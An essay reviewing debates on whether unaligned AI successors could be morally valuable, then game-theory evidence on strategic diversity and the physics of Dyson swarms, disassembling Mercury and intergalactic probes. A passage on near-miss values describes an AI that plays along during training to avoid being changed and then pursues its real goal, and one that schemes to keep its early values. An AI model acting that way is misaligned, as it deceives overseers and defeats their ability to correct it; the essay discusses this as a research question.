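In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want.

Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that they are thinking of AIs as children who will grow up and make some strange new kind of art. He thinks comparing AIs to the corporations we create is just as reasonable. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the stars in pursuit of some distorted version of profit. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, which comments on his essay and was written partly with GPT-4, criticizes both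 comparisons. Children share our biology and much of our experience, and nobody can copy a child a million times. Corporations have no feelings, and laws restrain them.

Christiano also separates an AI's welfare from its goals. He argues that we might owe kindness to a conscious AI and still have good reason to keep it from running the galaxy. People could easily confuse the two, especially if companies make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. Anyone who objected to handing the universe to such a company might then seem cruel. Christiano thinks the goals matter far more for the long-run future. In the comments, he considers an AI that wants certain objects to exist, and those objects happen to be conscious and enjoy themselves. He would expect little value from this, because nobody would be trying to make the objects' experiences good.

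Christiano still believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his main example does not involve human culture. In it, we simulate evolution on a planet like ours until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than our own, then give that civilization control. If we would want strangers to take that chance on us if our positions were reversed, the golden rule suggests that we should be willing to take it on them. We could first test whether they would do the same for others. Christiano doubts that small differences in their history would matter much. For instance, he sees no reason to think their lives would be worth less if their planets were on average 10% smaller than real ones.

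One reader objected that such a successor is good only because it shares our values, which makes it aligned whatever its origin. Another proposed asking whether we could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about us were different, but said they did not know which facts are essential. Which facts are essential also matters for AIs trained on human culture, since they would have our books but lack our bodies and evolutionary history. Christiano's simulated strangers would differ from us in another way, because they would have a history like ours but would not have our books.

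Some readers doubted that even our own descendants would resemble us. One expected that after a million years of genetic engineering and uploading, they would seem about as ridiculous to us as a paperclip maximizer. The reply was that a caveman would be appalled that we have no caves or campfires, until he learned that houses are better shelter. On this view, wants stay much the same and only the ways of satisfying them change. The first reader answered that an upload differs from us far more than we differ from cavemen. A related worry is that a future run by AIs pursuing what is objectively good would be alien to us. Forethought replies that human values will probably change a great deal over long periods anyway, so this objection doesn't apply only to AIs. It adds that people could agree to let present human values govern the space around us and leave the distant galaxies to whatever is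 best.

Christiano's very loose guess was that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms could recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He might have revised that to zero or to more than 90% after further thought. JDP estimated a one-in-three chance of a successor worth 70%, which gives an expected value of about 23%. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since Christiano was writing before today's language models and neither of them derived the numbers from data. Christiano still preferred an aligned AI to a good successor, because it would leave people free to decide later what kind of minds to create.

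### What training data might pass on

Matthew Barnett replied to Christiano in 2024 with *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. He was more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano, and wrote that this came more from thinking about the kind of AIs people are likely to build than from comparing them to children. Developers will probably begin by training a model on an enormous amount of human writing, full of ideas about what is worth having. Barnett expects these ideas to strongly shape an AI's preferences, even if the result differs from what any human wants. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that such AIs would probably be conscious and would think as we do in many ways, so he would be happy to give them legal standing and some control of the future, as he would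 with human children.

Barnett acknowledges that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. A model that can explain why people love music may not care about music itself. This gap is the weakest point in the argument from training data. The data does provide concepts that an AI's goals could be built from. JDP considers this a large change from the situation Bostrom described in 2014, when nobody could say even in principle how to express "happiness" in a computer program before a superintelligence existed. But JDP does not believe that good values will appear by default, and describes the problem as having gone from seemingly impossible to "merely tricky".

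Barnett also thinks that arbitrary goals might matter less than they seem. Wanting a luxury watch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but getting the watch can still make someone happy, and a civilization of AIs might take a similar satisfaction in paperclips. He doubts that consciousness is rare, because octopuses and humans both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If AIs can feel such satisfaction, a monotonous future could be good for those living in it, though it would still be monotonous.

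Barnett's post mainly addresses utilitarians, who judge a future by its total welfare. Most humans are not utilitarians and want, for instance, to keep wild places wild even where data centres full of happy minds might produce more welfare. He therefore sees no strong reason to expect more total welfare under human control than under unaligned AIs, and says either could produce more.

The longest criticism in the comments was that he looked for value in the wrong place, by writing mostly about minds that satisfy their wants while they produce and consume things. The critic expected most of the value to come from people who deliberately set out to create good lives, because a computer designed for that purpose could hold far more welfare than one that produced it by accident. The result would then depend on who tried, and the critic expected humans to become wiser and more altruistic as they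 reflected, and to agree more with one another than with AIs. By the critic's own standards, leaving the future to other humans would keep perhaps 5 to 20% of its value, and leaving it to unaligned AIs perhaps 1 to 5%. The critic conceded that this was not a clear and strong case against unaligned AIs.

Another commenter, Rohin, built a toy model. Suppose that human moral concepts allow a million value systems and that living humans hold a thousand of them in equal measure, including Rohin's. An AI that shares human values gives Rohin's a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI draws its own thousand at random from the million. Rohin's system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, and would then have a weight of one in a thousand. Its expected weight is therefore one in a million. So even if an unaligned AI shares our moral concepts, any particular person should expect it to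 give their values far less weight than an AI that shares human values would.

Barnett replied that the next generation of humans will also change its values, and that few people consider this a catastrophe. Rohin would worry if future people came to believe that the only glory was in war, but expected to have much more in common with them than with an AI, because they would share so much background. Barnett and Rohin thus disagree about how much an AI can come to share human values through human text, without a human body and upbringing. Rohin thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an AI. The usual training method uses the reward to adjust the network from outside, and the network never receives the reward as something it could feel.

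Barnett and Rohin were also imagining different AIs. Barnett used "unaligned" to mean an AI that relates to its owners roughly as an employee does to an employer. An employee doesn't share all the employer's aims, and so has to be paid, but is cooperative and belongs to the same culture. Barnett assumed that companies would keep training AIs to behave in humanlike ways because nobody would buy them otherwise. Rohin thought such an AI would already be a considerable success. Barnett's case is persuasive for this kind of AI, but it applies much less to one that behaves well only while people are watching.

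### Whether training could land close to human values

Everyone in these discussions agrees that AIs will not want exactly what humans want. In 2022, David Udell asked what rules out a near miss, meaning an AI that has some human values but lacks others. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* answers that a near miss is far too complicated for training to find.

The counterargument compares training an AI with evolution. Evolution selects only for spreading genes, so an ideal animal would want to spread its genes. But no reptile can understand what a gene is, so evolution could not produce that desire. Instead it produced the first simple desires that worked well enough, such as a liking for sex, and humans inherited them. Training a neural network is also a blind search, which keeps whatever performs well, whether or not it is what the makers intended. If training favours simple solutions,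 it will find some crude goal that produces good behaviour in training long before it finds anything as intricate as human values. Values close to human ones would also be intricate, and Udell compared hoping for them to hoping that a puddle on a kitchen counter would turn back into ice cubes.

How strongly a preference for simplicity favors the crude goal depends on how much simpler that goal would be. In the standard mathematical version of this preference, each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its weight. If two goals work equally well in training and one takes a thousand more bits to describe, its weight is lower by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, a number with 302 digits. If the difference is only ten bits, the factor is about a thousand.

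A goal takes less description when the concepts it refers to are already available. Evolution could not give a reptile a goal that referred to genes, because the reptile had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what people mean by friendship, beauty and boredom before later training turns it into an agent, so a goal that refers to these things may need only a short description. This is probably the best reply to Udell's argument, and it draws on JDP's point about concepts. But the model also has a concept of "whatever earns a high rating". A goal that refers to this would be at least as easy to describe, and training would reward it just as well.

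*The problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk from AI, similarly argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. It also warns that not knowing the goal is no reason to assume even odds of a good outcome. That warning is sound, but we also can't infer how likely a bad goal is from the share of possible goals that are bad. Although most possible arrangements of letters are gibberish, a language model writes English because training makes some arrangements more likely than others.

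One commenter replied to Udell by suggesting that human values grew out of curiosity and the pursuit of power. If so, a search that favoured simplicity could find those drives, and something like the complexity of human values would follow. The same commenter doubted that an AI would pursue one fixed goal for ever, since humans do not. The first argument works only if simple drives lead to similar results in very different minds, but octopuses are curious and have not developed anything like human friendship.

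Another commenter denied that training follows a pure simplicity rule. Real systems also have limited time to compute, which excludes some solutions that are short to describe but slow to run. And if a partly trained network already has goals, it may behave in ways that keep later training from removing them. Its final goals would then depend on the order in which it learned things, and goals that appeared early would have an advantage. The commenter thought this could leave an AI with several values, but they would not be human ones, so the result might be variety that nobody in the discussion would have chosen.

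A third reply was that designers, unlike evolution, can aim for a particular result. If engineers make one small mistake when sending a rover to Mars, it will probably miss by only a little, because the rest of the flight was aimed at Mars. People who aim an AI at human values and make a few small mistakes might also come close. Someone else in the thread remarked that even evolution did fairly well, since many people want children for their own sake. JDP would question that example. Birth rates have fallen for two centuries as children became more expensive and less useful to their parents, which suggests that much of the desire for children was a desire for the benefits they brought.

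Udell's side answered the Mars comparison with the possibility of deception. An AI with some unrelated goal might realize during training that it will be changed unless it behaves as its makers wish. It would then appear to head straight for Mars until they released it, and then turn towards its real goal. That goal need not resemble theirs, provided the AI was good at playing along. The commenter who had proposed the comparison replied that this would be like a rocket exploding on the launch pad, a large failure that designers will try to prevent. Training might also give the AI roughly the intended goals before it became clever enough to deceive anyone. If it already valued friendship or novelty by then, it would use its later cunning to try to keep those values through the rest of its training.

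## Whether the best strategy is varied or monotonous

An AI without a taste for novelty would keep only as much variety as its best strategy required. People who expect a dull future think variety is mostly a sign that nobody has found the best strategy yet. Others think some problems always leave more to solve, so an agent facing them would have to keep inventing.

In 2022, *The Last Paperclip*'s author and a critic argued about this on LessWrong. The author thought a paperclip maximizer could have an endless supply of mathematics to do. The critic replied with examples from games that people or computers play almost perfectly. The critic argued that beginners have few coherent strategies, middling players have many, and players approaching perfection have few again. The critic pictured the range of strategies as a diamond, with a superintelligence at its upper tip.

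### What near-perfect play looks like

Computers have found the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from all possible checkmates. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. The critic pointed out that these wins contain little of what people love in chess. The moves look arbitrary even after long study, and the only explanation for them is that an exhaustive search shows they win.

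This is good evidence that perfect play can be incomprehensible, but weaker evidence that it is repetitive. A 500-move win passes through hundreds of different positions. People may find it dull because they can't follow it.

The critic's next example was Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. When a professional crushes a weaker player, the final board is a plain expanse of stones with a few holes. But a finished board shows little about the game that produced it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the parts of a position are connected. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Their "tension" score is high when a single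 move can affect many parts of the board.

In every kind of game studied, tension rose in the opening, peaked in the middle and fell as the players settled their borders. It was very high among beginners, who get into crowded local fights, and fell steadily as players improved, which fits the critic's view. But some tension remained at the top level, where strong programs playing one another had about as much as today's professionals, or slightly more. The tension score measures complexity within a game, not differences between games, so it can't show whether the programs keep finding new ways to play.

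*The Last Paperclip* suggests that a maximizer might look less like perfect play in Go than like a tool-assisted speedrun, in which someone uses software to plan every button press and finish a video game as fast as possible. Its author finds these runs fun to watch. The critic answered that in many of them the character twitches on the spot for half a minute and then jumps to the victory screen. Players had found a way to finish *Elden Ring*, designed to occupy experts for many hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by exploiting a bug that flung them across the map. Working out such a route can be fascinating, but it happens only once, because the game never changes and every later run with the best route is the same.

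Speedruns show that a shortcut can remove nearly everything interesting about a task. No one knows whether nature has comparable shortcuts. The author conceded that a paperclip maximizer would be much less interesting if it could set off a change in empty space that spread at the speed of light and left densely packed paperclips behind. Without such a shortcut, it would still have to mine, build and travel.

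### Nine games shaped like spinning tops

The critic's diamond closely resembles a hypothesis about the games people enjoy. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that a game's strategies form a shape like a toy top standing on its point. Height represents strength, and the width at each level represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

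They tested this on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the video game *StarCraft II*. For most of these they gathered about 1,000 programs that differed in how far ahead they looked and how they made random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose. For *StarCraft II* they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a program made by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They then compared how every program did against every other.

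To measure diversity, they looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, which in these games is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. They grouped the strategies in that mixture as the top cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest until none were left. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves belong to one cluster. A fourth move that beat all three would form the top cluster by itself, and the original three would form the second. A large cluster means that players at that level need many different strategies.

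In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest strategies. Even the strongest programs on the 3×3 Go board needed more than one style, which Czarnecki and colleagues attribute to the game's symmetries. They also simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with a strategy that beat the whole population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a certain size nearly all populations reached the best one. Czarnecki and colleagues expect a population to need less diversity as it gets stronger. If so, an AI might need many styles while it was learning and very few afterwards.

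The study supports the critic, but most of its boards are tiny, and a program that can search nearly all of tic-tac-toe has little room for a distinctive style. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that the *StarCraft II* result reflects how AlphaStar's makers trained it and may not describe the game as a whole.

Some of the variety in the middle is also a kind nobody would miss. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, each beating the next. In the proof, both players use their early stones to signal an identification number, look up who is supposed to win, and then play to produce that result, which no human player does.

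The shape also did not appear in some games theorists invented for study. In Blotto, each player secretly divides units among several battlefields, and whoever sends more units to a field wins it. The clusters kept growing as strength increased, because a player who always uses the same division loses to anyone who notices it. A very simple form of poker gave a similar result.

Blotto may be the better model for a war between AIs. People choose games in which they steadily improve with practice, but nobody chose the universe for that reason. If two AIs have to send fleets to distant stars before either can see what the other has sent, the more predictable one will be at a disadvantage. But with ten units and five battlefields, there are only 1,001 possible deployments, made up of 30 ways to split the units, arranged in different orders. A perfect Blotto player would keep choosing among these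 at random and never need a new one. Hidden moves therefore give a strong AI a lasting reason to be unpredictable, but not necessarily to be inventive.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals could soon learn from programs far stronger than any human. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), a DeepMind article, reported that players of all levels were trying new moves and reconsidering centuries-old advice. If variety shrinks as players approach perfection, human play should have grown more uniform afterward.

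Professional Go play at first became more novel after AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They found the first move in each game that created a sequence new to their records. This move tends to come later as records accumulate, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier.

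Shin and colleagues also used KataGo to measure how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Professionals had improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points and novel ones by about 1.1. Novel moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than the others, and this gap shrank to about 0.1. Quality also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, so players were not only memorizing what the programs did.

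Over a longer period the change looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He measured diversity as the effective number of openings in use, which is lower when a few openings dominate. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared.

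These results are compatible, because a player can begin with two very common moves and still reach a new sequence by the tenth. Play can also become newer and more uniform at once if everyone adopts the same new move. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that found players converging on fewer patterns after AI arrived. They found that whole-board tension in professional games began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Modern players seem to handle more complicated positions without necessarily using a wider range of openings.

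The variety of Go openings may depend as much on how players communicate as on how well they play. Beheim found that openings were especially varied in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and that diversity fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from this that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate the effect of the programs from the effect of the networks through which people use them. By analogy, AIs that share every discovery immediately might become uniform sooner than AIs separated by light years.

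Many players and fans nevertheless find AI-inspired openings repetitive, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. It also reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That rate alone does not seem to be evidence of imitation, because Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of all the professional moves in their records matched KataGo's choice, and most of those players had never seen such a program. The two figures may, however, cover different parts of the game.

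*Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts and found that 60% thought heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, and 70% thought style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess completely. All of them still considered surprise important when humans play one another.

None of this shows what happens near perfection, because humans are still far from it. Beheim notes that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, the human would win about one game in 1,600. Programs that learn without human guidance are more informative. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, and Beheim argues that such programs arrived at many of the openings humans already preferred. A chess program that taught itself did the same. This supports the critic, since very different learners seem to arrive at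 the same few good ideas.

### Undecidable problems

The author's strongest-sounding argument was that if any undecidable problem matters for filling the universe with paperclips, even a perfect maximizer will always have interesting mathematics left to do. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop.

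The critic correctly replied that an agent may never meet the hard cases, or may arrange to avoid them. We can tell that a program that only counts to ten will stop, even though no procedure can tell us this for every program. Engineers who need a program to finish can put a fixed limit on every loop. Linux runs certain small programs inside its core only if an automatic check shows that they end. The check rejects some programs that would have ended, but programmers can rewrite those.

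Tiling is an even closer comparison. In 1966, the mathematician Robert Berger proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of tile shapes, whether copies of them can cover an infinite floor without gaps. But anyone who just wants to cover a floor can use squares. An AI that wants to fill space can likewise choose an easy shape, unless its goal requires an awkward one. Undecidability means that hard problems will never run out, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to work on them.

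Some goals would give an AI a reason to keep looking for new ideas. In the Busy Beaver game, players look for the longest-running program of a given size that eventually stops. No single procedure finds it for every size, so an AI that wanted to solve the game for ever larger programs would always need new ideas. The author listed this among games whose perfect play is interesting, along with Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and listed tic-tac-toe and checkers as dull. An AI with a goal like solving the Busy Beaver game might fill its galaxy with mathematicians, while one that wanted paperclips could leave the hardest questions unanswered.

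Each player in Go can play perfectly with a single fixed strategy, though the author also wondered whether perfect play might require an endless range of strategies, chosen at random so that the opponent couldn't predict them. Go has a finite number of positions, and under rules that stop players from repeating a position forever, every game ends. Both players see the whole board and take turns. In any such game, each side has a fixed strategy that does as well as any random mixture. Randomness becomes necessary in games such as Blotto and poker, where players move at the same time or hide what they have.

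### How a universe differs from a board game

Players of a solved game can repeat the same perfect line because they begin from the same position every time. But an AI spreading through a galaxy cannot start over, and it would meet stars of different sizes, ages and surroundings.

It is also unlikely to find perfect play. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no one could store a table of the best move in each position. The difficulty grows quickly even on small boards. KataGo's published opening books may be close to optimal on a 7×7 board and may cover most of the best openings on 8×8. But KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* describes several optimal lines on 8×8, and one of the simpler ones may be more complex than everything on 7×7. On 9×9, the books are very far from comprehensive, according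 to *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*.

Adding one row and one column therefore seems to have made best play richer, which weakens the inference from tiny games that perfection must be simple. However, a perfect player needs only one of the optimal lines and, as the critic pointed out about equilibria, may never learn the others. The variety that a strategy permits will disappear if standardizing has even a small advantage, such as needing fewer kinds of spare part.

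An AI that can't find the best method might also settle for a good one, as the cheesecake eater does, and never solve the problem. A maximizer can often divide its work into separate jobs, too. An AI that had designed a good factory for one cool red star could build nearly the same factory around billions of others, whereas a chess player can't treat one difficult game as a billion easy ones. Much of the work in the universe may be no more complicated than a board game, even though the universe itself is far more complicated.

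### Rules, rivals and the cost of thinking

Makers of online games change the rules regularly, partly because players would otherwise settle on the best strategy and stop experimenting. The critic thought the universe would become monotonous because nobody changes the laws of physics this way. If one design of machine turns out to be overwhelmingly good, nobody will weaken it to give the others a chance. This argument would be decisive for an AI working alone under laws it fully understood. But when an AI has rivals that keep learning, which strategies work can change even though the laws of physics do not.

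A rival also makes it harder to avoid difficult problems, because an AI can choose easy problems for its own factories, but an enemy will look for ones it can't solve. The critic thought the balance between the two AIs in *The Last Paperclip* would collapse almost immediately, leaving trillions of years of plain paperclip production. The author admitted giving the weaker side a head start so that it could always flee at 99% of the speed of light. But the author thought a real maximizer would have to stay intelligent if other intelligent beings occupied most of the space it could reach, unless some trick of physics let it defeat them easily. Nobody knows how common such beings are.

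Even with rivals, thinking is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. The critic's examples were computer worlds where programs compete for limited memory and processing time. In Core War, programs try to crash one another inside a shared memory, and some of the successful ones are only a few instructions long. The critic concluded that the winner is usually a simple, fast copier or attacker with no understanding of or concern for what it destroys. But simple programs can sustain several strategies. Core War players compare programs that copy themselves to paper, programs that bombard the memory to stone, and programs that search for their enemies to scissors, because each type tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third.

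Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990, is also mixed evidence. Ray released a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let copying errors produce new versions. Shorter programs evolved, including parasites of about 45 instructions that used their neighbours' copying code. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites. So competition produced a tiny ecology rather than a single winner. The advantage of being short also depended on how Ray allocated processing time. He could give every program the same amount, which favoured short ones, or give longer programs enough extra time to remove their disadvantage.

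Suppose copying time is proportional to a program's length. One program has 40 instructions and another has 80, and the extra 40 let it recognize danger. The short program doubles its numbers twice as often, so in the time the long one grows from one copy to about 1,000, the short one reaches about a million. The long program can keep up only if danger destroys at least 29% of the short programs in each round of their copying, while its own copies all survive. If the world is safer than that, the less intelligent program outgrows the more intelligent one. The critic observed that many AI experiments hide this effect because the simulated creatures' brains run outside their world, so thinking uses none of that world's resources. If it did, the critic expected the brains of simulated soccer players to stay extremely simple.

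Unlike these programs, a large civilization can spread the resources used for research across many factories. One research centre can design a factory and send the plans to a billion stars, so even an enormous amount of thought adds almost nothing to the resources each factory requires. That makes continued research easier to sustain, but it also allows the factories to be simple and alike. Each star would need its own clever mind only where local dangers changed faster than new plans could arrive, and where surviving them was worth the energy the mind used.

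## What an efficient civilization would build, and what it would dismantle

If one factory design can serve a billion stars, how the future looks depends heavily on what the factories are for. Nearly every ambitious goal requires energy and matter, and physicists know roughly how much of each is within reach. We can therefore ask whether an efficient AI would have any use for the huge projects people imagine, such as a sphere around the Sun or a fleet of ships to other galaxies, and if so, in what form and for how long.

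### Why an AI would want the Sun's light

An AI would need energy to mine, build and travel, but the easiest use to put a number on is thinking. A computer erases information whenever it overwrites its memory or corrects an error, and each erased bit releases some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules every second, enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> erasures.

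Earth catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of this light, so an AI that ran on the sunlight reaching Earth could manage at most 6 × 10<sup>37</sup>. Once its chips were close to Landauer's limit, better engineering on the ground would help very little, but collectors in space could multiply its computation by two billion. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to capture starlight for any goal that takes more computation than one planet can power. It would have much less reason if it only wanted to prove one theorem and keep the proof safe.

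Running the computers colder would also help, but cold surfaces radiate less heat. To shed the Sun's whole output at 300 K, a sphere of computers would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K, the same energy would allow ten times as many erasures, but each square metre would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much heat. The sphere would therefore need a radius a hundred times larger, extending far beyond Pluto. A computer that used all of a star's light efficiently would be much larger than the star, and most of its structure would be there to radiate heat.

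### A cloud of foil

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that astronomers look for civilizations that had surrounded their stars. He reasoned that industry growing by 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, and would then be limited by the mass of the planets and the energy output of the star. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would make a shell two to three metres thick, which Dyson thought people could live on comfortably.

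A solid shell around the Sun would not work, because its parts could not all orbit and the material would have to hold itself up against the Sun's gravity. At the Earth's distance, a dense shell would have to withstand more than twenty times the pressure that even perfectly arranged chemical bonds could bear. The Sun's pull on the different sides of a uniform shell also cancels out, so the shell would drift, and any knock could eventually send it into the Sun.

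Engineers who study the idea now usually picture a Dyson swarm, a great number of separate collectors in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, made into mirrors and spread around the Sun at about Mercury's distance, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think even this is more than the mirrors would need, and that the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts.

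Dyson's shell has about 500 times as much material per square metre as the half-millimetre version, largely because he was designing a place to live. An AI building only for power would not need floors, soil or air. Science fiction favours the inhabited kind, such as Larry Niven's Ringworld, a vast band of land and sea around a star. The efficient kind would be more like a solar farm. If each collector measured one square kilometre, the swarm would need about 42 quadrillion of them, and an AI would have little reason to use more than a few designs. There would also be little to see from outside. Dyson expected a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, emitting as much energy as the star inside it, but as infrared radiation invisible to human eyes.

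### Taking Mercury apart

Building the swarm might be more spectacular than the result. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power launches material into space, perhaps electromagnetically, and the rest is lost or used to process the material. Five years later, that material has become orbiting collectors that beam power back to Mercury to launch more, so growth is exponential. Assuming that collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power and that half the planet's material is suitable, they calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days. Most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

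Heat is a bigger obstacle to dismantling Mercury than energy. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's full power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would settle at about 97,000 K. The most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 K, so the launchers would melt long before the surface got that hot.

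Suppose that for every joule spent on lifting material, another joule heats Mercury. If the machinery could survive at 4,000 K, the surface could radiate that heat fast enough for the planet to be dismantled in about 50 years. At 2,000 K, roughly where Mercury's rock and iron melt, dismantling it would take about 850 years. That is much longer than the figure of 31 years, but the delay would matter little to a civilization that expects to last for billions of years.

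thequantummilkman also points out that lighter collectors might avoid the problem. A film of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick would need only about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. Even at 2,000 K, the planet could radiate away the heat from lifting that much in under a year and a half. The asteroid belt contains about seven times as much material as the film requires. An efficient AI might therefore build its first swarm and leave nearly all of Mercury where it is, until it found another use for the metal.

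### Probes to other galaxies

A swarm of solar collectors around a star would give an AI enough power to reach other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending each galaxy a self-copying machine that weighs about 30 grams. The machine would land on an asteroid, use local materials to build a factory and surround a star with collectors, then launch copies of itself to the rest of the galaxy. Two or three generations of copies would be enough to reach nearly every star.

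Most of a probe's mass at launch is fuel for slowing down when it arrives. Launchers near the Sun supply the initial speed, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for that.

| Rocket used for braking | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with all the Sun's light | Launch time if the machine weighs 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
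| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times allow for losses in the collectors and launchers. They also include spares, two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where a collision with a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

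*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Beren, 2026) is more cautious about the hardware but reaches a similar conclusion. Its probes weigh about 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, and are needle-shaped to minimize the area exposed to oncoming dust. Each galaxy might require a hundred or a thousand probes. The launchers could be chains of magnets hundreds of times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, with each magnet firing as the probe passes. Even so, trillions of launches would use only about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years.

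Expansion that takes so few resources appeals to almost any AI that wants more of them, but it need not change the galaxies it reaches very much. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a civilization might send "police probes" just to stop rivals or runaways from getting there first. It would then control a billion galaxies that looked as they do now.

### Why a patient agent might put the stars out

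A swarm captures a star's light but doesn't make the star any more efficient at turning mass into energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its whole life. Matter falling into a black hole can release a far larger share of its mass as energy, because it speeds up and heats up on the way in and radiates much of that energy before it disappears. Beren puts the theoretical maximum at 42% of the mass for a rapidly spinning black hole, and thinks 30 to 40% might be achievable.

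Converting 42% of the Sun's mass to energy would supply its present output for about six trillion years, some 600 times as much energy as it will give off by shining. Lifting the gas out of the Sun would use perhaps a few tens of millions of years' worth of that output, which is negligible by comparison. Beren therefore expects advanced civilizations to move on from Dyson spheres by taking stars apart, feeding the gas to black holes and putting the collectors around those instead.

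*On Eating the Sun* identifies the same target with a different argument. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a limit on how many operations a computer can perform each second from its total energy, including the energy in its mass. For one kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. No known machine comes close, but the limit implies that the ideal computer would be built out of the Sun's matter and would not depend on its light. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us.

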